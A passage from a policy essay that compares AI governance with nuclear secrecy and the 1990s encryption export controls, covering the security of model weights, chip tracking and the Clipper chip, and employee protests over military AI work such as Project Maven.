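Export rules reach further, because they can treat telling a foreign national about controlled technology as an export, even if the conversation takes place in California. However, they exempt fundamental research that scientists ordinarily publish. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the export control list, but it exempted models whose weights anyone could download. The Trump administration announced in May that it was withdrawing the rule, just before companies had to comply. Had the rule survived, a company could still have escaped it by publishing its model's weights, although the rule was meant to keep them from rivals.

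The Restricted Data rules could apply to AI directly, but only to what a model reveals about nuclear weapons. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, argue that a model that produces a workable bomb design may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled the design from public sources. The model's weights might also be born secret if anyone could extract the design from them. A company can filter the answers of a closed model it runs, but it loses that control once it publishes the weights. Zhang and Henderson think a company would very likely be liable. That seems too confident, because the main precedent is one judge's preliminary ruling in a case the government later dropped.

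Congress could pass a similar law for AI research, and Warren's opinion suggests that a specific statute would help the government in court. But Warren also saw no reason why the public needed the technical details of a hydrogen bomb, whereas engineers use published AI methods in ordinary products such as translation software. A judge would therefore probably ask for stronger evidence of harm. Cryptography, which also has many civilian uses, raised the same problem in the 1990s.

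### Staff, beliefs and penalties

Even a valid law would be hard to enforce among researchers used to publishing their work. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that some might leak because they believe software should be open, much as Fuchs leaked because he believed in communism. Others might act for money or out of loyalty to another country. According to the essay, money will probably matter more than it did in the Manhattan Project, because the penalties for stealing from a company are lower and private firms have no equivalent of the security clearance.

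The penalties are lower, but under a 1996 law, stealing a trade secret can still bring ten years in prison, or 15 if the thief means to help a foreign government. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of taking confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while he was involved with technology firms in China.

International staff are a harder problem because the companies need them. Among leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, slightly more had taken their first degree in China than in the United States, according to the think tank MacroPolo. Excluding foreigners might stop some leaks, but it would send talented people to competitors. In the 1950s the United States deported the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen over unproven suspicions of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China. The Manhattan Project had to accept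 a similar risk of leaks because it depended on refugee physicists, including Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* also argues that spies will matter less if AI improves mainly because developers use more computing power, since there will be fewer brilliant ideas to steal. The argument is reasonable for ideas but not for model weights, because a thief who copies the weights gets the product of all that computing without paying for it.

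### The costs of secrecy

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered whether more secrecy would be desirable. He treated openness about scientific results, code, data, safety methods and plans as separate choices, since a developer can share one without the others. He thought more openness would mostly be good in the short term because it would speed up progress and spread the benefits.

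Bostrom was more worried about the long term. Sharing results helps competitors catch up, so a leading developer that paused to make its system safer might lose its lead. But openness also makes it less likely that one small group will monopolise the technology. He saw a good case for sharing safety methods and letting outsiders examine a developer's goals and plans, even if the developer kept some technical work private. His argument for keeping a large lead assumes that the leader would use it to work on safety.

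Zaidi and Dafoe were concerned about how secrecy affects decision-makers. Groves could dismiss his critics by pointing out that they hadn't seen the secret evidence. He told Truman that the American monopoly would last a long time. Vannevar Bush, the chemist James Conant and Szilard all expected a Soviet bomb much sooner, but secrecy rules prevented a proper debate. Military planners were also poorly informed. In January 1946 they drew up a plan that required 196 bombs, including reserves, to attack 17 Soviet cities, but the United States had only about seven bombs at the end of that year.

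Secrecy also weakened trust. In February 1946, reports of Soviet spies strengthened supporters of military control and reduced public support for international control. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge exceptions, such as confidential diplomacy that a hostile public might otherwise have stopped. The danger for AI is that a few officials or executives could overestimate their lead and nobody else would have the information to correct them.

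Removing secrecy can be difficult as well. Wellerstein calls it "sticky" and warns other scientific fields to think hard before adopting it. In Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021), Aftergood objected that Hazel O'Leary, Energy Secretary from 1993 to 1997, had released a great deal, including a full list of American nuclear tests and the size of the plutonium stockpile. But he agreed that her successors mostly returned to the earlier secrecy practices.

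### Companies choose to withhold their work

The best-known early decision to withhold an AI model came from a private organisation. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but declined to release the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or generate spam. OpenAI first released a version about one-twelfth the size, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

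By then, two recent graduate students from Brown University had built and released their own version with about $50,000 worth of computing. The staged release gave researchers some time to study the risks, but OpenAI could not have kept this kind of model scarce for long.

Commercial reasons for secrecy soon became more prominent. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 in 2020 and kept the weights private. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and methods, citing both competition and safety. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told *The Verge* that competition was the more important reason at the time. Google, which had published much of the research behind these models, also began to withhold more of its results.

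The result may look like nuclear secrecy from outside, but the law treats it very differently.

| | Restricted Data | Trade secret |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To keep weapons knowledge from other countries | To keep a commercial advantage |
| How information becomes secret | Automatically, because of its subject | The owner takes reasonable steps to hide it |
| A person who discovers it independently | Must keep it secret too | May use, sell or publish it |
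| Longest prison term for one offence | Life | 15 years |
| Who can release it | The Department of Energy | The owner |

A company can therefore publish a dangerous method whenever it likes, or keep a harmless one secret for as long as secrecy is profitable. The public also has fewer ways to challenge a company's decisions than a government agency's. Citizens can request government records and sue if an agency refuses, and members of Congress can question officials in closed sessions. These checks are far from perfect. Groves, for example, took particular care to keep the Manhattan Project's budget from Congress. But an AI company owes the public little information unless a law requires it. In 2025, California passed a law that makes the largest developers publish their safety policies and protects employees who report serious dangers.

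### Protecting weights in 2026

Wellerstein's doubts about written secrets have an exception that matters for AI. A country with the plans for a bomb still has to build factories and train people to use them. He told D'Agostino that the code of a computer virus, by contrast, is already the finished technology. Model weights are similar, because a thief needs suitable chips to run them but doesn't have to repeat the training.

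AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* notes that copying a model's weights would be trivial for someone with unrestricted access, even though the files can take up terabytes. When Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers in 2023, somebody posted them online about a week later.

Companies can at least keep model weights in a few well-guarded places. RAND, a research institute, contrasts weights with algorithmic insights (the techniques and know-how that improve AI), which are spread among many people. Guarding weights is a little like guarding plutonium, except that an inventory won't reveal a theft if the thief copies the weights and leaves the original behind.

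In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo explains that RAND began with model weights because producing them takes many expensive inputs, including computing power and training data. His team's 2024 report described five levels of security and concluded that the highest, meant to stop the most capable governments, was not yet achievable. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held its weights. The company designed them mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, and did not promise that they would stop a determined government.

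Tighter security also slows research. Miles Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that if fewer employees can see a model, fewer can help improve it. He also describes distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the answers of a better one without access to its weights. A company can't easily prevent this without making its product less useful. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

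Competitors can also catch up through their own research and then publish the result. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. By December 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese and still some months behind. That lag is within Ord's range for wartime leaks, though here the developers publish the weights themselves. The American government could require perfect security at every American company and still be unable to stop a Chinese developer from publishing a comparable model a few months later.

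## What did the 1990s dispute over encryption show?

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s the American government had a near monopoly on the subject, though with weaker legal backing than its monopoly in nuclear weapons. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, employed many of the country's experts and classified what they learned. Over the next 25 years, university researchers and software companies took over much of the field, while the government tried to limit what they could publish and sell.

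### How outsiders caught up with the NSA

Traditional encryption requires the sender and recipient to share a secret key beforehand, which is awkward for strangers. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University described public-key cryptography, which avoids this problem. Each person has two related keys, and publishes one while keeping the other private. Anyone can lock a message with the published key, but only the private key will unlock it. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT soon produced a practical version, known as RSA after their initials. It works because a computer can easily multiply two large prime numbers but cannot easily recover them from the product.

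British government cryptographers had worked out much the same ideas by 1974, and their agency kept them secret until 1997. The secrecy made little difference because outsiders found the method independently within a few years.

*Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (Leung 2019), an Oxford doctoral thesis, describes how the NSA tried to keep work on cryptography from spreading. In 1977 its officials told the National Science Foundation, the main funder of public research on cryptography, that federal law gave the NSA exclusive control over the subject. When a foundation official challenged this, the NSA officials backed down and offered to review grant applications instead. That July an NSA employee warned the organisers of an engineering conference that papers on encryption might break the export laws, but the conference went ahead. In 1978 the government issued secrecy orders on two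 patent applications, one from a Wisconsin professor and one from a freelance inventor, and withdrew both after public protests.

The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then tried to win researchers over. In a 1979 speech, he warned that open discussion of cryptography could seriously damage intelligence work, and called for cryptographic information to be secret from the moment it was created, like nuclear weapons data. He also asked a council of universities to consider limits on publication. Its study group rejected compulsory restrictions but agreed that researchers could send the NSA their papers voluntarily. Many did, and the agency reportedly suggested changes to fewer than 10% of the papers.

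This arrangement depended on everyone's goodwill. In 1989 the NSA demanded that Xerox suppress a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle. Xerox complied, but a reviewer who objected leaked a copy online, and the NSA withdrew its demand.

By then encryption was also a business. In 1977 the government had adopted an IBM design as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which banks came to use widely. IBM had cut the key from 128 bits to 56 at the NSA's insistence. Leung says changes to the cipher's inner workings weakened it too, but the final design resisted a method of attack that academics didn't publish until about 1990. In the 1980s the NSA tried to replace DES with sealed chips containing secret algorithms. Companies that had already paid for DES objected, and the government renewed the standard in 1988. A few years later a trade association counted 288 American encryption products and 210 foreign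 ones.

### The 40-bit limit

Americans could use any encryption they liked within the United States, so the government controlled it mainly by restricting exports. Encryption was on the munitions list, alongside tanks and missiles, and a company needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. Officials often classified their reasons for refusing a licence, and companies had no way to appeal. From 1992 the government offered quick approval for mass-market software if its keys were 40 bits or shorter.

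A bit is a 0 or a 1, so a 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. Going from 40 bits to 56 multiplies it by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, and going from 56 to 128 multiplies it by 2⁷², or about 4.7 × 10²¹. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that could try about 90 billion DES keys a second. The table shows how long a machine that fast would take to try every key of each length.

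| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9 days |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 430,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

On average an attacker finds the key halfway through, and the foundation's machine cracked a DES message in 56 hours. With 128 bits, a million such machines, each a million times as fast, would still need about 120 million years to try every key. (RSA keys have to be much longer for the same protection, because an attacker can factor the number instead of guessing.)

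In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 ordinary workstations. American companies were therefore selling foreign customers encryption that a student could break. Maintaining a stronger version for the home market cost extra, so many companies sold the weak one to everybody.

### PGP, Bernstein and the retreat

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a freelance programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet, and programmers in cities including Amsterdam and Auckland helped with the next version, which used 128-bit keys. Federal prosecutors started investigating Zimmermann in 1993 for a possible export violation, then dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. By that time MIT Press had printed PGP's source code, the instructions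 that programmers write and read, as a book. Anyone could buy the book, post it overseas and scan it back into a computer.

The rules looked silly when the State Department applied them to books. In 1994 it decided that Philip Karn, an engineer, could export a textbook containing encryption code without an arms licence but needed one to export a floppy disk with the same code.

Daniel Bernstein, another Berkeley graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. Officials told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. He argued that source code is speech and that the licence system was a prior restraint, the kind of advance ban the government had sought in the hydrogen bomb case. A district judge agreed, as did two of the three judges who heard the appeal in May 1999. Leung counts this as a victory for researchers, but it was incomplete. The appeals court withdrew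 the decision later that year so a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In April 2000 a different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but left open whether national security could still justify requiring a licence.

The government retreated from its export controls in stages. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop products that the police could unlock. In 1998 the administration allowed exports of stronger encryption to American companies' foreign subsidiaries, among others. From January 2000, companies could sell retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a single technical review. Programmers could also post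 free source code online if they told the government where it was. Exports to a few embargoed countries remained illegal.

The courts were only one reason for the change. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. Online shopping and banking needed strong encryption, and foreign companies were ready to supply it. By 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives had cosponsored a bill to relax the controls.

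### The Clipper chip

Export controls did nothing about criminals who used encryption inside the United States. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed to deal with them through key escrow, an arrangement in which someone else keeps copies of the keys so that the authorities can decrypt messages when the law allows it. A new part called the Clipper chip would encrypt telephone calls as follows:

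1. The factory programmed each chip with a serial number and a permanent secret key, and split a copy of the key into two parts. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, held one part and an office of the Treasury held the other. Neither part was any use alone.
2. When two people started an encrypted call, their telephones agreed on a temporary key for that call.
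3. The chip scrambled the conversation with the temporary key. It also sent a short block of data containing its serial number and a copy of the temporary key, locked with the chip's permanent key.
4. Police with legal authority for a wiretap recorded the call. Using a key common to all Clipper chips, they read the serial number.
5. They sent the number and proof of their authority to both agencies, and each agency supplied its part of the permanent key.
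6. The police combined the two parts, unlocked the temporary key and listened to the call.

Clipper was much stronger than DES against anyone without the escrowed key parts. Its 80-bit keys allowed almost 17 million times as many possibilities. The scheme was voluntary, but the administration encouraged its use by promising easier exports for products that contained the chip. The Justice Department agreed to buy 9,000 devices from AT&T to get the market started.

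Of the 320 comments the government received on the Clipper plan, all but two were negative, and in a 1994 poll 80% of the public opposed it. Companies doubted that foreigners would buy a telephone whose keys the American government held. The algorithm was secret, so most outside researchers couldn't examine it, although a small invited group did and reported that it was strong. Civil liberties groups suspected that the voluntary scheme would later become compulsory, and FBI files released in 1995 confirmed that the bureau had wanted this. Even the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission objected. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a flaw that could let people use Clipper's encryption while blocking police access.

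Other buyers took fewer than 8,000 devices, and by late 1995 the key escrow scheme had plainly failed. The government had not needed anyone else to want plutonium, but key escrow could work only if ordinary people bought the devices that used it.

The administration tried again in 1996 with a plan, soon nicknamed Clipper II, under which private "trusted third parties" rather than government agencies would hold the keys. It again offered easier exports in return. The following year, a group of leading cryptographers published a study of the technical risks of such systems. Thirteen big computer and software companies later proposed an alternative. Few companies adopted the government's plan.

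### Delay, and what it cost

The controls did not stop strong encryption, which now protects ordinary telephones and websites around the world. In a RAND report, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) concludes that the controls very likely limited its spread for a time. But determined users could still get it, and they were probably the people who worried the security agencies most.

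Public-key cryptography had been publicly known for almost 24 years when the government relaxed its export rules in 2000, but the controls can't account for all of the delay in its use. In the 1990s many organisations didn't know what encryption could do for them. Use also grew more slowly than expected after 2000, when the rules were no longer much of an obstacle. Leung cites analysts who blame incompatible standards, though some of that incompatibility came from the old split between domestic and export products. Even the FBI conceded that export controls might have slowed sales inside the United States, where the government said it wanted strong encryption. The controls therefore seem likely to have delayed use by several years, though nobody can say exactly how many.

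American companies lost sales, by some estimates worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The weak products also remained a security risk long after the rules changed. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using export-grade keys, because programmers had never removed them from the software. Vermeer attributes vulnerabilities found in 2023 in a police and emergency radio system to the same practice of weakening encryption for export.

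The dispute also damaged trust in the NSA, and later events damaged it further. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the agency had worked secretly to weaken commercial encryption products and standards. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make a flawed NSA method the default in RSA's software. After failing to get access through an open scheme, the government had sought it covertly, with help from some companies.

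### The lessons that Leung and Vermeer drew

Leung had studied one of the clearest failures of export controls, yet she predicted in 2019 that the American government would gain more control over AI, partly through export controls. Her encryption chapter helps explain why. She found that the government became more willing to use its legal powers as a technology matured and seemed more important to security. She also found that some companies quietly cooperated throughout, including AT&T, which built the first Clipper devices. But a government's greater willingness to use its powers does not necessarily make them more effective. By the end of the 1990s, even the security agencies recognized that they could not stop software and algorithms from spreading.

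Vermeer calls the episode a cautionary tale. He advises policymakers to be wary of any plan that depends heavily on controlling software or model weights. He also warns against policies that set national security against economic strength, since a strong industry is part of a country's security. In his account, the voluntary review of papers worked at first because academics and the NSA agreed that the agency had a legitimate interest. That agreement broke down as businesses came to depend on encryption and felt excluded from the decisions.

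Vermeer's warning about software is well supported as far as copying goes, but the case for applying it to AI is weaker because the two technologies require different resources. PGP ran on an ordinary personal computer, and a competent programmer in any country could write something similar from published papers. A company training a leading AI model needs a data centre full of advanced chips that only a few manufacturers can make. A government that can't keep a method secret might still limit who can use it on a large scale.

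AI companies also have different interests from the software companies of the 1990s, which wanted their encryption in as many foreign computers as possible. A developer that sells access to a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines, and a foreign copy would severely damage its business. On this point the developer and the security agencies want much the same thing. A developer that publishes its weights is in a position more like Zimmermann's, because it can't recall the copies.

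The value of a delay depends on how people use it. The NSA gained years in which it could read more foreign messages than it otherwise could have. Open-weight models are only some months behind the best closed ones, so a rule that kept weights secret might gain a few months for testing or building defences. Those months could matter, but a country would have to decide in advance how to use them.

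Vermeer's economic advice is sensible but hard to follow. Selling advanced chips to China earns an American company money it can spend on research and also strengthens a rival's AI industry. Reaching a consensus with the company won't remove that conflict.

### A licence to export model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control AI much as earlier administrations had controlled encryption. Its rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations, a hundred times the cap that the draft treaty on superintelligence later proposed. Companies based in the United States and a group of close allies could move weights among most countries without applying each time, if they met security conditions. The rule exempted published weights and any closed model trained with less computation than the most powerful open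 model, so fewer closed models would have needed a licence as open models improved.

The exemption for published weights resembles the treatment of free encryption software in 2000. It made commercial sense because a company gains nothing from a licence requirement on something its customers can download from a competitor.

The rule gave the government leverage that the NSA had lacked, because it applied to some weights produced abroad if the developer had trained the model on advanced chips subject to American rules. A foreign AI developer might well need Nvidia's chips, whereas a foreign cryptographer in 1995 needed nothing from the United States except perhaps published research.

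The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal in May 2025, before anyone found out whether this would work, and promised a replacement. It objected that the rule burdened companies and offended the many countries that faced limits on chip purchases. These objections had more to do with the limits on chips than with weights, so the withdrawal is poor evidence that controls on weights can't work. No replacement that covers weights appears to have taken effect by early December 2026, and Congress has focused on chips.

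If a government tried again, a developer might cite Bernstein's case. In the withdrawn opinion, the judges relied on the fact that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to one another, and stressed that they were not saying all software is expressive. Weights are billions of numbers that a computer produces in training and people can barely interpret. A court could still protect them, perhaps because researchers need them to study a model, but the argument would be harder to make than Bernstein's.

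### Tracking and disabling chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, though the Trump administration has since allowed some. Smugglers have been sending other chips to China through third countries. *Tracking AI Chips*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes location verification as a key proposal for stopping the smuggling.

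The most ambitious method times a signal. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies with a digital signature that only that chip can produce. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the message, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, and mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer without stealing the chip's secret key. Someone can also disconnect the chip, which gives an inspector reason to ask questions but doesn't reveal where it went.

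In May 2025 members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters verify where their chips are. One sponsor, Representative Bill Foster, also wanted chips that would not start without a licence.

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that back doors and "kill switches", which would let someone disable a chip remotely, would repeat the mistake of the 1993 Clipper chip. He argued that they would build in a weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. A few days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and shut-off features in a chip it sold in China. Nvidia denied that the chip had such features.

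The comparison fits kill switches well. Like a store of escrowed keys, a secret command that can disable thousands of machines is dangerous because whoever steals it gains power over all the owners at once. The comparison is much weaker for location checks, because a signed reply to a timing signal doesn't let anybody read the customer's data or stop the machine. The commercial objection to Clipper still applies, though. Foreign buyers may distrust any feature that the American government requires, and the summons in Beijing suggests that some already do.

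In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, also objected that the bill's chip-tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster recalled that Nvidia's representatives had told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Newsroom America took the quotation from *MIT Technology Review*. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

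Nvidia's later actions make Foster's account more believable. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for customers to monitor their chips across data centres. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Nvidia confirmed that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. A year later, IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that Nvidia would require some foreign cloud companies to use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits.

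The announcement came shortly before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that he admitted smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China but maintained that the company had obeyed the export rules. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) presented Fleet Intelligence as a tool against smuggling and said that no company could stop the problem alone. Nvidia had therefore accepted some tracking, which it designed itself, under pressure from Congress, though no law required it. The government had less success with Clipper and had to buy most of the devices itself.

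In early December, senators were still considering the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills for the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On the day of the hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, backed a group of bills to tighten limits on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March 2026 is fairly mild. Under the terms quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, "to the maximum extent practicable". It could choose timing signals or settle for periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, objects that customers who know when auditors are coming can move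 things before the visit, and that nuclear inspectors avoid this by giving little or no notice. The objection is sound, although the word "periodic" wouldn't prevent the department from ordering surprise visits.

Even strict location tracking would not detect remote use of chips that stay in their approved location. Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, records Scott's complaint that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A chip in a Malaysian data centre would pass every location check while a company in China trained a model on it. To catch this, officials would need to know who was renting the chips and perhaps what they were running on them. A rule requiring that information would intrude on customers' private data, which would make Nvidia's comparison with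 Clipper much harder to dismiss.

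## Could companies and their employees refuse military work?

When Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use, according to Allen and Chan's 2017 study. DeepMind's founders could ask for this because they owned something Google wanted. DuPont had also bargained over its work at Hanford, but it had no say over what the Army did with the plutonium.

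A few scientists refused to work on the bomb. Lise Meitner turned down an invitation to join the British team at Los Alamos. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the laboratory at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its own bomb project. He promised security officers that he would not tell his colleagues why he was leaving. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 other scientists at Chicago signed a petition against using the bomb unless Japan had first heard detailed surrender terms and rejected them. Groves delayed the petition, and Truman probably never saw it.

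These refusals hardly affected the project. The government paid for the work and owned everything it produced, so a physicist who resigned took away only his own labour. He couldn't continue the research elsewhere, because no other American employer was building reactors or bombs. By 2018 AI researchers could choose among many employers, and those employers earned most of their money from civilian customers, so a company could refuse Pentagon work and stay in business.

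### Project Maven

In April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, set up a team to bring AI into military operations quickly. It became known as Project Maven. In his memorandum, which Leung quotes, Work wrote that the department needed AI "to maintain advantages over increasingly capable adversaries".

The team began with video from drones over Iraq and Syria, which were recording far more than analysts could watch. Engineers trained neural networks on frames in which people had labeled the objects. The software then searched new footage for 38 categories of object, such as vehicles, and drew a box around each one it found for an analyst to review. It did not choose targets or fire weapons, but it could speed up attacks by helping analysts find targets faster.

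Google joined the Pentagon's Project Maven in September 2017 as a subcontractor, supplying machine-learning software and engineering help. Executives later told staff that the contract was worth $9 million. According to internal emails obtained by The Intercept, Google's sales staff expected at least $15 million at first and eventually as much as $250 million a year. Fei-Fei Li, the chief AI scientist in Google's cloud business, advised colleagues in an email about how to announce the deal to "avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI".

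The news site Gizmodo revealed Google's role in March 2018. Google replied that the software only flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses. Employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the contract and to promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. They warned that the project would make it harder for Google to hire.

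More than 3,100 people had signed the letter when *The New York Times* published it in April, and the number later reached about 4,000, just under 5% of the staff of Google's parent company. About a dozen employees resigned. More than a thousand academics signed a separate letter supporting the protest.

On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. Google would still finish the work it had agreed to. A week later Pichai published AI principles under which Google would not design or deploy AI for weapons, for other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It would continue to work with armed forces on matters such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

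It is unclear whether Maven would have broken these principles, because Google had described the software as non-offensive and its executives would interpret the rule. Google did apply the principles in October 2018, when it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit them. It also lacked some of the required security certifications.

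### Who took over the work

The Pentagon continued Maven with other companies. Palantir, a data-analysis company that had sold to intelligence agencies from its early years, took over a large part of the work, as did Anduril, a young weapons company. Microsoft and Amazon received subcontracts worth about $50 million in total. Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines many kinds of military data, and in May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on its contract to almost $1.3 billion.

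Employees elsewhere had less success than Google's. In February 2019 a group at Microsoft asked the company to cancel a $480 million contract to supply the Army with augmented-reality headsets. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, refused, saying the company would not withhold technology from institutions that citizens had elected to protect their freedoms.

Google's staff therefore changed what Google did, and perhaps delayed Maven somewhat while new contractors learned the work, but they did not keep the technology from the military. That would have required enough of the capable companies to refuse, and several were eager to sell.

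### Belfield, Leung and the 2020 survey

Haydn Belfield, then at Cambridge, surveyed six years of such campaigns in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). He thought AI workers had won some notable successes, mainly because they shared a fairly coherent culture and were scarce. The shared culture helped them agree on what to demand, and scarcity made them hard to replace. Belfield did not assume that either condition would last, and he called the prospects for further activism uncertain.

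Leung's 2019 forecast had been less favourable. She predicted that researchers' political influence would shrink, though she acknowledged that the recent protests might suggest the opposite. She also expected companies to come under more pressure to serve national defence. Some would face criticism from the public and resistance from their own researchers, while others would sell to the state "with little friction".

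Leung based this on the growing state control she had found in American aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. Three cases are a small sample, and she chose ones that resembled AI in economic and military importance. Her expectation that some companies would willingly sell to the military relied less on theory, since Palantir and Microsoft were already doing so.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because Belfield explained how workers had won and Leung predicted how often they would win later. They differ on how much weight to give the events at Google in 2018. If scarce talent was the main cause, similar protests should have worked at other companies that depended on similar people, and Microsoft's refusal to give in to its employees counts against that. We can infer little about other companies from Google's experience if its unusually outspoken culture mattered more.

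To find out how common the protesters' views were, CSET researchers Catherine Aiken, Rebecca Kagan and Michael Page surveyed 160 AI professionals in American industry. They published the results in November 2020 as *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*. Almost four in ten respondents felt positive about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects, about as many were neutral, and roughly a quarter were negative. Respondents were more comfortable with humanitarian projects than with battlefield ones. Those who saw advantages in defence work mentioned interesting problems and access to unusual resources, while a leading reason to avoid it was discomfort about how the military would use the results.

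The survey is useful evidence against the idea that the whole profession opposed defence work, but it doesn't show much more. Even a perfectly random sample of 160 would give each percentage a margin of error of about eight points, and people who answer a survey about the Pentagon may differ from those who ignore it. The survey also measured attitudes, which are a poor guide to who will organise. Google changed course after about one employee in twenty signed a letter. A quarter of the staff could cause an employer a great deal of trouble, but only if they acted together.

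### Google drops its weapons pledge

Google's pledge lasted less than seven years. In December 2022 the company won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. On 4 February 2025 it removed the whole list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons, from its AI principles. In the new version, Google promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

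Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, both senior executives, explained the change in a blog post. They wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security, among other aims. Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, had once described the ban on military use as a condition of the company's sale.

Staff had tried to hold Google to the earlier promise. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the laboratory's staff, signed a letter asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations. In August *Time* magazine reported that they had received no meaningful response. Google had dismissed about 50 employees that April after sit-in protests over a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

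Roughly the same share of staff had won a major concession in 2018. The comparison is inexact because 200 people in one laboratory are easier to ignore than 4,000 across a company, but it fits Leung's forecast better than a simple account of worker power. Belfield's two conditions help explain what changed. Leading researchers were no less scarce, and by 2025 Meta was reportedly offering some of them more than $100 million, but the common culture had weakened. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made defence work more respectable in the technology industry, and OpenAI and Meta had relaxed their restrictions on military use during 2024.

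### The terms that Anthropic refused

The next large dispute began with the management of Anthropic, which had willingly sold to the military. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history, mostly from uncontested facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed its own contract with the company in July 2025.

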